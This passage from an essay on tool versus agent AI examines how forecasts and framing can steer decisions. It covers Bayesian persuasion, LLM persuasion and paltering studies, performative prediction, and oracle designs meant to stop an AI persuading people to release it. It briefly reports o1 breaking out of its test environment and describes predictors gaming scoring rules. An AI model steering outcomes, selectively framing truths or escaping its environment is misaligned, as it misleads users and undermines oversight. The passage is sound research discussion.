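Drexler expected narrow services to win economically despite the advantages of agents, but he didn't dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking for granted that such concerns are important. The post also warns that anyone who can build safe agents from narrow services could probably use the same methods to build unsafe ones.

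### The forecasts in 2026

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI because almost all existing software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky pointed to existing counterexamples. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without input from the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders.

For a while, chatbots that produced only text made Karnofsky's forecast look good. When *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) asked who had been right, one commenter gave him credit for partly foreseeing such systems, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were rushing to turn them into agents. Gwern has since proved right on this point. In 2026 the leading developers sell their models as agents that write and run software and complete long tasks with little supervision, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers.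 Drexler's forecast was partly right. Companies do give their agents bounded tasks, but they typically use one general-purpose model for many kinds of work instead of a separate narrow system for each.

AI companies build agents mainly for commercial reasons, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, observes that their users want agents. Karnofsky had considered that developers might race to build agents to gain power, which he called shortsighted greed. He gave less weight to ordinary customers who would rather have a finished job than a good plan.

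The products companies sell are weak evidence of what engineers can build. Many agents consist of a model and a loop that runs the commands the model writes, much like Tallinn's master program. A developer can remove the loop and display the commands for a person to read, which is the change from "execute" to "display" that Karnofsky described. The market shows only that most customers won't accept the delay this adds.

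The evidence on Gwern's second argument, that acting makes a system more intelligent, is less clear. Developers do train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, but the models also learn a great deal by predicting a fixed collection of text, as a pure tool could. However, Gwern notes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, learned to imitate agents because people with goals had written the text.

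Working out what the user wants, one part of Karnofsky's program, has turned out to be easier than his critics feared. Yudkowsky had called this step "magical", meaning that nobody had said how it would work. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests sensibly and doesn't take them to absurd extremes. So `construct_utility_function` no longer looks like the hardest line to write. But a system can understand what a user wants and still pursue something else, and the sycophancy of current models shows that understanding doesn't guarantee good answers.

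People also disagree about what "tool" means. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI is a tool because agency requires intention and self-reflection, which machines lack. This is compatible with everything Gwern predicted, because a program that books a flight has carried out an action whether or not it has intentions.

Removing the loop doesn't undo the training, and this matters more for the separation claim. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If a developer confined such a model to displaying plans, it would be a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but its learned tendencies would still shape its plans and its words. The motive version of the separation claim therefore needs more than a restriction on output.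 LawZero tries to meet this need with its Scientist AI by changing the training instead.

The move to agents also challenges the division-of-labour version, because an agent skips the `report` step. A traveller who asks a tool for flights sees the prices, departure times and layover lengths, and decides how much an extra hour of sleep is worth to her. If she asks an agent to book the trip, it may have to make that trade-off itself, and she may not learn how until the ticket arrives.

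## Selecting and wording a true answer

A traveller who uses a flight-search tool makes her own choice, but only from the flights and details on the screen, so the tool's designers can influence her without showing anything false. Designers of forecasts can do the same. Even if every probability a patient reads is calibrated, her decision may still depend on which probabilities she reads and how they are worded.

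### The honest prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much one person can influence another purely by selecting what the other learns. They imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation, and why.

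If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant then has a 0.5 probability of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
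|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. The investigation doesn't help her, since she would be right just as often if she ignored it and acquitted everyone.

Honesty about each result doesn't prevent this, because the prosecutor exercises his influence before there is a result to report. The laws of probability require only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it:

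0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

Many investigations meet this condition. The prosecutor picks the one that brings as many defendants as possible up to the judge's threshold. To do this, he has to convince her that the other 40 are certainly innocent, but he loses no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway.

The judge's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help her, and neither would following Jeffrey's advice to ask for a probability instead of a verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can do just as well by reporting only a recommended action, so the problem is what the investigation can reveal, whatever form the report takes.

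The judge's values do limit the prosecutor. Suppose a share p of defendants are guilty, and she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t. If t is higher than p, he can obtain convictions in at most a share p/t of cases. A judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal has a threshold of 0.9, so if 30% of defendants are guilty, he could get her to convict at most a third of them all.

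A predictor's designer has a similar power. In the earlier example, two equally large groups of patients have risks of 0.05 and 0.35. A model that forecasts 0.2 for everyone is calibrated, and so is one that gives each group its own risk. Suppose a clinic earns a fee for each treatment. If the patients' threshold for accepting treatment is 0.1, the clinic earns more from the first model, because everyone accepts. If the threshold is 0.3, it earns more from the second, because the higher-risk group accepts, while nobody would accept under the first.

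The prosecutor's success assumes that he commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these assumptions fairly describe drug trials, whose designs companies must register beforehand, and schools that choose how coarse their grades will be. They also prove that a persuader who can't commit never gains more than one who can. So 60% is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve, but only if the judge is rational and knows how he selected the evidence. If she wrongly believed that the investigation flagged only guilty people, he could flag everyone and she would convict them all. Most people who read a chatbot's answer know much less about what it left out than the rational judge knows about the prosecutor's evidence.

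### The same figures in other words

Wording can change decisions even when the information stays the same. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reproduce, the figures were these:

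| Alive out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment itself | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Some people read how many patients would be alive at each point, and others read how many would have died. Radiation was chosen by 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures and 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The wording affected physicians as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

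The choice between the treatments does involve values. Radiation gives a better chance of surviving the first year, and surgery gives a better chance of surviving five years. A patient who mainly wants to be at a wedding next summer could reasonably choose radiation. A doctor could steer her towards either treatment by mentioning only the one-year figures or only the five-year ones. But "10 die" and "90 live" describe the same outcome, so changing the wording gives her no reason to change her mind.

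Tversky and Kahneman also show that the way options are presented can lead people to make choices that are worse by their own standards. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. Yet 73% chose the worse combination. When the researchers presented the combined amounts instead, everyone chose the better one.

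Relative and absolute risks are a more common case. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack over ten years from 2% to 1%. "It halves your risk" and "it lowers your risk by one percentage point" are both true. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of how health professionals and the public respond to different ways of presenting risks. People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but they judged the benefit to be larger when it was given as a relative reduction (by 0.41 standard deviations) and found that format more persuasive (by 0.66). The relative figure also omits the starting risk. A drug that cuts a risk from two in a million to one in a million halves it too, so a patient who hears only "half" can't compare the benefit with the side effects.

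A persuader can choose both what to reveal and how to frame it. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) extends the prosecutor's problem to this case and uses language models to find framings that have the desired effect.

### What language models choose to say

The recent experiments closest to prediction test how language models respond to the wording of a probability. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 dilemmas about health, money, careers and legal rights and asked seven models for advice on each, giving the probability either of success or of failure. The advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it hardly ever flipped between yes and no. Most often, a model that was uncertain when given the chance of success advised against the action when given the chance of failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice in 63%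 of cases and the other six models in 22% to 33%. None of the seven was among the newest models by the end of 2026.

Zhang and colleagues had three people rate a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On average, the raters thought the answers to the failure version made the action sound riskier (3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24). Two patients who ask a model to interpret the same prognosis could therefore get different advice because one typed "60% chance of recovery" and the other typed "40% chance of not recovering". Models can also introduce a new framing themselves. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how this happens in summaries, where a model may omit, add or alter details of the original.

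Most experiments with human readers concern persuasion in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations. On British political issues, the models moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale. The models seem to have gained this advantage by giving more information. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited models to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12 and the advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

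A model that makes only true claims can still mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, nearly all of them false. The model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when allowed to lie, and by 4.55 points when instructed to make only accurate claims. The effect was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations under the accuracy instruction. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as when it was allowed to lie.

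About 6% of its claims were still false, so this wasn't a pure test of selection. But belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call the technique "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression, so checking each claim separately can't detect it.

Outside such conversations, the effects look much smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models' effect had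 fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted their participants again, typically after ten months. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

These results are less reassuring about forecasts than about politics. A patient who asks about her chances has raised the subject herself, is paying attention and may decide the same week, before any effect fades. The lung cancer study is better evidence about such a patient than the political experiments are, though it is over 40 years old and its participants only imagined being ill.

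### Whose standard of relevance

The simplest remedy is to convert every description of a problem into one standard format. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would choose consistently if they did this, and that they rarely do so unprompted. Software can do the conversion for them. When Zhang and colleagues put every probability into a single format, the share of cases in which a model's advice changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

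Standard formats can help people too. In a randomised trial of choices between two heartburn drugs, published by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch in 2009, 68% of people who saw a box listing each drug's benefits and side effects chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who got the usual small print. But somebody has to choose what the box lists. For lung cancer, a box with only five-year survival would make surgery look better, however neutral its wording.

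Another remedy is to show several framings, such as "90 live and 10 die". This adds a few words and seems clearly worthwhile. But longer answers aren't necessarily more neutral, since the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people by giving them more information. Extra facts don't reliably remove a framing's effect either. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open cards with further information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Most remained sensitive to the wording, and in two of them it still changed the share of safe choices by 28 to 66 percentage points. Students who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may already have been more careful.

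A warning can also help when somebody intends to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. But such a warning wouldn't help when a developer has left out a relevant figure by oversight, because there is no intent to disclose, or in the prosecutor's case, because the judge already knows that the prosecutor intends to persuade.

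A machine could instead answer only the question the user asked. This would stop it from volunteering one-sided facts, but many questions have several correct answers. If a patient asks how dangerous the surgery is, the machine could answer that 10 in 100 die during or soon after it, or that 66 in 100 die within five years. And if she asks only about surgery, a strictly literal machine won't mention radiation as an alternative, even though patients often need help knowing what to ask.

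All these remedies require a standard of relevance, as does the "informative accuracy" that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted from an oracle. Decision theory offers one that depends on the user's own values. The value of a piece of information to her is the amount by which she can expect it to improve her decision:

value = E[max over a of E(U(a) | information)] − max over a of E[U(a)].

U(a) is how good the result of action a is to her. For the judge, U is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Without any investigation, her expected utility is 0.7. The prosecutor's investigation leaves it at 0.7, so its value to her is zero. The investigation that always reveals the truth raises it to 1, so its value is 0.3. If she could choose the investigation by this standard, the prosecutor would lose his influence. A machine that ranked investigations for her would need information about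 how bad she considers each error, but it wouldn't have to judge whether she was right about that.

So the standard of relevance needn't be a moral one. For the component version of the separation claim, this means that a program can use the same replaceable utility function to choose what to display and to rank actions. The division-of-labour version is harder to defend, because it fails whenever someone else's utility function controls the display, even if every forecast is calibrated and the user makes the final decision.

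The machine has to learn what the user cares about. It can ask whether the next year or the next five years matter more to her, but she may not know until she has seen some figures, and the first figures she sees may influence her answer. It can also guess, but if it learns from her approval, it may select the facts she enjoys hearing, which is sycophancy by omission. A patient may sincerely prefer not to know her prognosis, and a machine that respects her wish is still using her standard to choose what to tell her. It is no longer using her standard if it hides the figures because patients who don't see them give it better ratings.

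A leaflet or a default setting has to serve many people with different values. If it has room for only one survival figure, its designer must decide whose decisions matter most, and that is a moral judgment even if she bases it on a survey of what patients want.

The user's standard is also inadequate when other people bear the consequences. If the prosecutor were the user, he would most value the investigation that flags 3/7 of the innocent defendants, and a machine could design it for him without making any false forecasts. Its developers could make it refuse, but only by giving weight to the defendants' interests, which the prosecutor disregards.

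## Predictions that change what they predict

Some forecasts change the facts they describe. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the route it predicts will be fastest, that route may jam. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that looks wrong afterwards because a government believed it and acted to stop the disease.

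A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Such predictions matter here because two of the main arguments that prediction can be separated from value judgment assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes. One argument is that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, and the other is the proof that true probabilities serve every user.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

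When people react to a model, it can go out of date as soon as they start using it. Engineers usually retrain it on new data, people react to the new model, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a mathematical framework for this process. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model, and ℓ for the loss function. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

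PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data gives the same model. For a single probability scored by squared error or log loss, a stable forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is correct once announced.

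Stable and optimal forecasts can differ. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 if the forecast is 0.5, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to that probability. The only stable forecast, meaning one that matches the probability it produces, is about 0.633, with an expected squared error of 0.232. A forecast of 0.7 raises the true probability to 0.65, so it is wrong by five points. But its expected squared error is lower, at 0.230, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

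If the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists. Herbert Simon used this fact in 1954 to argue that pollsters could publish correct election forecasts even if voters reacted to them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model, and that stable and optimal models are close together, if the loss is smooth and curved enough and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. Without such conditions, retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk of all, as in a case described in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021).

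Engineers can easily check that a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), checking that a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires comparing the model with every other model on the data that each would produce. But a stable model isn't necessarily useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes and still make forecasts that a whole class of statistical tests can't distinguish from the truth.

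### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

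The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. The newspaper rewards the AI with the quadratic score, which equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
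| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

A forecaster scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is false, since the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding one, and making it nearly guarantees the run. Among the honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score, although savers would much prefer 0.1.

The first section's formula for expected squared error explains what has gone wrong. With f(q) in place of a fixed probability, the expected error of a forecast q is

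f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second penalises dishonesty, as before. An ordinary forecaster cannot change the first term, but the newspaper's AI can shrink it by pushing the probability of a run towards 0 or 1. So once forecasts affect patients, log loss and squared error are no longer neutral between illness and health, and favour whichever outcome is easier to predict. Training a model only for accuracy therefore does not guarantee the motive version of the separation claim.

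Requiring honesty would rule out announcing that a run is certain, but it would leave three correct answers. The content version holds for each, since each is an ordinary probability. But choosing among them takes a value judgment, as with the messages to patients about their treatment, unless someone chooses at random and leaves the savers' money to chance.

### How dishonest the best forecast is

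For squared error, a little calculus gives the size of the problem. If the best-scoring forecast q lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − 1/2),

where f′(q) is the rate at which the true probability responds to the forecast. For the coin, this is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the five points by which the best forecast exaggerates. The best forecast is honest only if it is exactly 1/2 or if a small change in it would have no effect.

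A different scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. Such situations are also normal. If nature picks the function f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between the extremes is the best forecast. They also proved an upper limit on the dishonesty:

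distance between p and f(p) ≤ L × M / γ.

L is the fastest rate at which outcomes respond to the forecast. M is the greatest steepness, and γ the least curvature, of the scoring rule's graph of expected score for honest forecasts. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, the gap in probability is at most L/2, so a forecaster with little influence can't gain by being very dishonest. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best forecast's distance from it is at most the limit on the gap divided by 1 − L.

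With two possible outcomes, designers who know a limit on L can choose a rule that makes the gap as small as they like. The rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use for this grow exponentially with the forecast, so they penalize mistakes very unevenly. If a change in the forecast can change the outcome's probability by the same amount, and the gap has to stay below 0.01, the rule must penalize a mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. A model trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Every rule that keeps the gap this small has a similar defect.

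These rules also favour one end of the range. If the designer lists "run" as the first outcome, the best forecast for the newspaper is close to 0.9, and if she lists "no run" first, it is close to 0.1. The order of the list, which seems a clerical detail, would decide whether savers lose their money.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best forecast and the truth arbitrarily small for every situation with a given L. The remaining error grows at least in proportion to L when L is small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes under the quadratic score, and the average gap was 0.10. The situations were artificial, so this average is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a real forecaster.

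### How such a predictor could arise

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019) presents the problem as a story about a machine for predicting everything, whose only task is to keep its errors small. The characters have to work out whether the machine would steer the world towards outcomes it can predict, even though nobody gave it that goal.

Developers train ordinary models on records of the past, which no forecast can change, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways the problem could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep only the models whose forecasts come true, which favours models that influence events. A model trained on the past might behave differently once it can affect the future. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some method other than the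 usual step-by-step correction of errors.

A predictor may not need to represent itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to the story, describes a hypothetical machine that knows of another predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true. If the machine revises its own forecast until the forecast seems plausible, it can arrive at a self-fulfilling one by trusting the other predictor. So removing a model's knowledge of itself wouldn't completely solve the problem.

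### Forecasts that nobody reads

Since the trouble comes from people reading the forecast, one solution is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this design a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume a worst case in which the machine is extremely intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement.

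Each time someone asks a question, a random device hides the answer with some small probability. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the forecast and gives the oracle its score. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if not, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Persuading a reader to release it would earn the oracle nothing. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

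Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network on 26 invented companies. The companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25 if the forecast was hidden. If it was published, a company's profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 would make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

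The network was designed to predict what the company would earn if no forecast were published, but an investor who reads "6" wants to know what the company will earn now that the forecast is public. The fixed point, 10.5, would be correct after publication, but it is further from what the company would have earned without a published forecast. A counterfactual oracle is therefore less accurate about the actual future, but it has no incentive to shape it. This tradeoff is good when publication changes little, but poor for an epidemic if people need to know how many will fall ill after the government has responded.

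The design also limits which questions people can ask. If someone asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, doctors must still try the treatment so that the answer can be scored. When an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate. It also needs a measurable target, so people have to choose in advance what to predict, which raises the same problems as using costs as a stand-in for illness.

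### Short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People read its answers, so it can be scored every time. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" has little chance of persuading anyone to release it.

This oracle design can still cause a bank run. Suppose a newspaper's oracle is asked whether a run will happen. If it answers "yes", a run follows with probability 0.946, and if it answers "no", the bank survives with probability 0.919. "Yes" is right more often, so an oracle scored on accuracy would give that answer and cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the design is unsuitable for questions like this one, where giving an answer can make an unlikely event likely. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

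A short list does let people ask for things they can't define in advance. To find the most promising of several research projects, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. Their judgment of "better" can be entirely subjective. But then the oracle is predicting their approval, as a reward model does, and it may learn to pick projects that impress them.

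People can also easily bypass the length limit by accident. Suppose they think any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask two oracles for half the answer each. If neither oracle can be scored until both halves are in, the oracles could produce halves that are safe separately but form a harmful message together.

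### Training that ignores influence

A third approach is to let people read the forecasts but train the model as if its forecasts had no effect. After each announcement, the developer takes the resulting probability of a run as given and moves the forecast towards it. This is sometimes called myopic training, because the correction ignores how the next forecast will affect the world. In code, the developer stops the gradient, the signal used to improve the model's score, from passing through f.

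Suppose the newspaper first announces 0.5. The true probability of a run is then 0.476, which becomes the next forecast, and later forecasts keep falling until they reach 0.1. If the newspaper starts at 0.7, the true probability is 0.718, and the forecasts rise to 0.9. In both cases the AI ends up giving an honest forecast, one that matches the true probability once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such training settles on a nearby fixed point if outcomes around that point respond weakly enough to the forecast, and that prediction markets also end up near fixed points if no trader is large.

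The training gives the AI no reason to prefer a run to calm, which supports the motive version of the separation claim, but it doesn't protect the savers. A first forecast of 0.59 leads to a sound bank and one of 0.61 to a run, whether or not the engineer chose the starting value deliberately. She could use the model only for questions with a single, harmless fixed point, but to identify them she would need to know a good deal about how the public reacts. Hudson also lists ways that a predictor could start exploiting its influence even though no gradient ever rewarded it for doing so.

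### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

People can also ask for a separate forecast for each way they might react. A bank could ask for the risk of default at each interest rate, so that the rate it chooses no longer makes the forecast wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that customers may still change their finances to get a more favorable forecast. Even so, a decision maker most needs forecasts of what each action would lead to, and Karnofsky's tool was supposed to supply them.

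In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposes futarchy, a system of government in which voters say what they want and speculators say how to get it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. For each proposed policy, speculators would bet on what welfare would be with and without it. The government would adopt the policy if estimated welfare was higher with it, and would cancel the bets about the option it rejected.

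This applies the division-of-labour version of the separation claim to a whole country. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson explains that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the way it combines information, because it does that badly. The economist Tyler Cowen has replied that he doesn't think values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Even if they can, the bets have a technical flaw.

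Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to be profitable. A prediction market currently puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her only for improving the forecast for the option the company chooses.

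If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind. Her forecast for wind is the same as the market's, so she earns nothing. If she corrects the figure for solar but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She can then expect to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for improving the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3. The company never finds out that she lied about wind, and its chance of profit is 1/3 instead of 2/5.

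In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision maker consults one expert and always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts about that action. In their example, one action has a 0.5 chance of the outcome the decision maker wants and another has a 0.25 chance. An expert paid by log score earns more on average if she understates the first action's chance so that the decision maker takes the second, whose result is easier to predict.

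Chen and colleagues found that a decision market can guarantee honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen, however small. The market must also divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the company invests in wind with probability 0.99 and in solar with probability 0.01, and so multiplies any score for solar by 100. An honest expert can expect 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9 for her correction, the same as she could have gained by lying. If she also lies about wind, she can expect to lose 0.32. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones she is less likely to pick.

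The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes do something she believes is a mistake. A company can perhaps tolerate building the wrong power plant once in a hundred decisions. But a government can't promise to start a disastrous war with probability 0.001, and if it makes the promise without meaning it, the experts have no reason to be honest about wars.

Chen and colleagues propose instead asking an expert for a recommendation and paying her according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. If the company pays her a share of its profits, she will recommend wind, and the company never has to choose at random. But the payment depends on the decision maker's preferences. A company can set such a payment easily, because profit is already a number. For a government, somebody would have to write the public's values into the expert's reward, and any mistake would distort her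 advice. With a single expert, a decision maker can't combine a reward based purely on accuracy, a guarantee of honesty and the freedom always to choose the option that looks best.

### Predictors that compete

Hudson found a way around this result by using at least two predictors. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others, so their final scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the company towards an easily predictable project, the others' accuracy scores rise as well, so it gains nothing.

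Suppose two predictors know that the chances of profit are 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If both falsely say that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and their scores cancel out. But if either told the truth about wind, the company would switch to wind and the honest predictor would outscore the other by 0.32. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast, the decision maker takes the action she most prefers and receives honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this.

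In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models so that they could learn to exploit their effect on the decision. A model trained alone became very accurate about the actions that the decision maker took, partly by steering her towards predictable ones. It became less accurate about the other actions, and her results stopped improving. When models competed, they became more accurate about all the actions, and her results continued to improve. Competition also removed most of the steering from a model that had already learned to do it.

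Unlike a share of the profits, the method keeps the decision maker's values out of the score, so it is the best support in this literature for the division-of-labour version of the separation claim. Its main weakness is that it assumes all the predictors have the same information. If one predictor has more information about solar than its rival, it will probably beat that rival whenever the company chooses solar, which again gives it an incentive to understate wind's prospects. Hudson's experiment tested for this with slightly different versions of one model and found no dishonesty, but models from two different companies might differ much more.

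The actions must also be described in enough detail. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks which restaurant she would enjoy without saying what she would order. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal could lead her to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant would solve this, and a procedure that repeatedly halves the list could find the best of 1,000 options in about ten comparisons.

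### Accurate models that harm patients

All these schemes are meant to make forecasts accurate despite their effects. But sometimes people want a forecast to turn out wrong. A doctor who learns that a patient will probably have a heart attack tries to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish for a particular outcome. If a hospital judges a model by its accuracy after doctors start using it, the hospital may reward the model for heart attacks that doctors failed to prevent.

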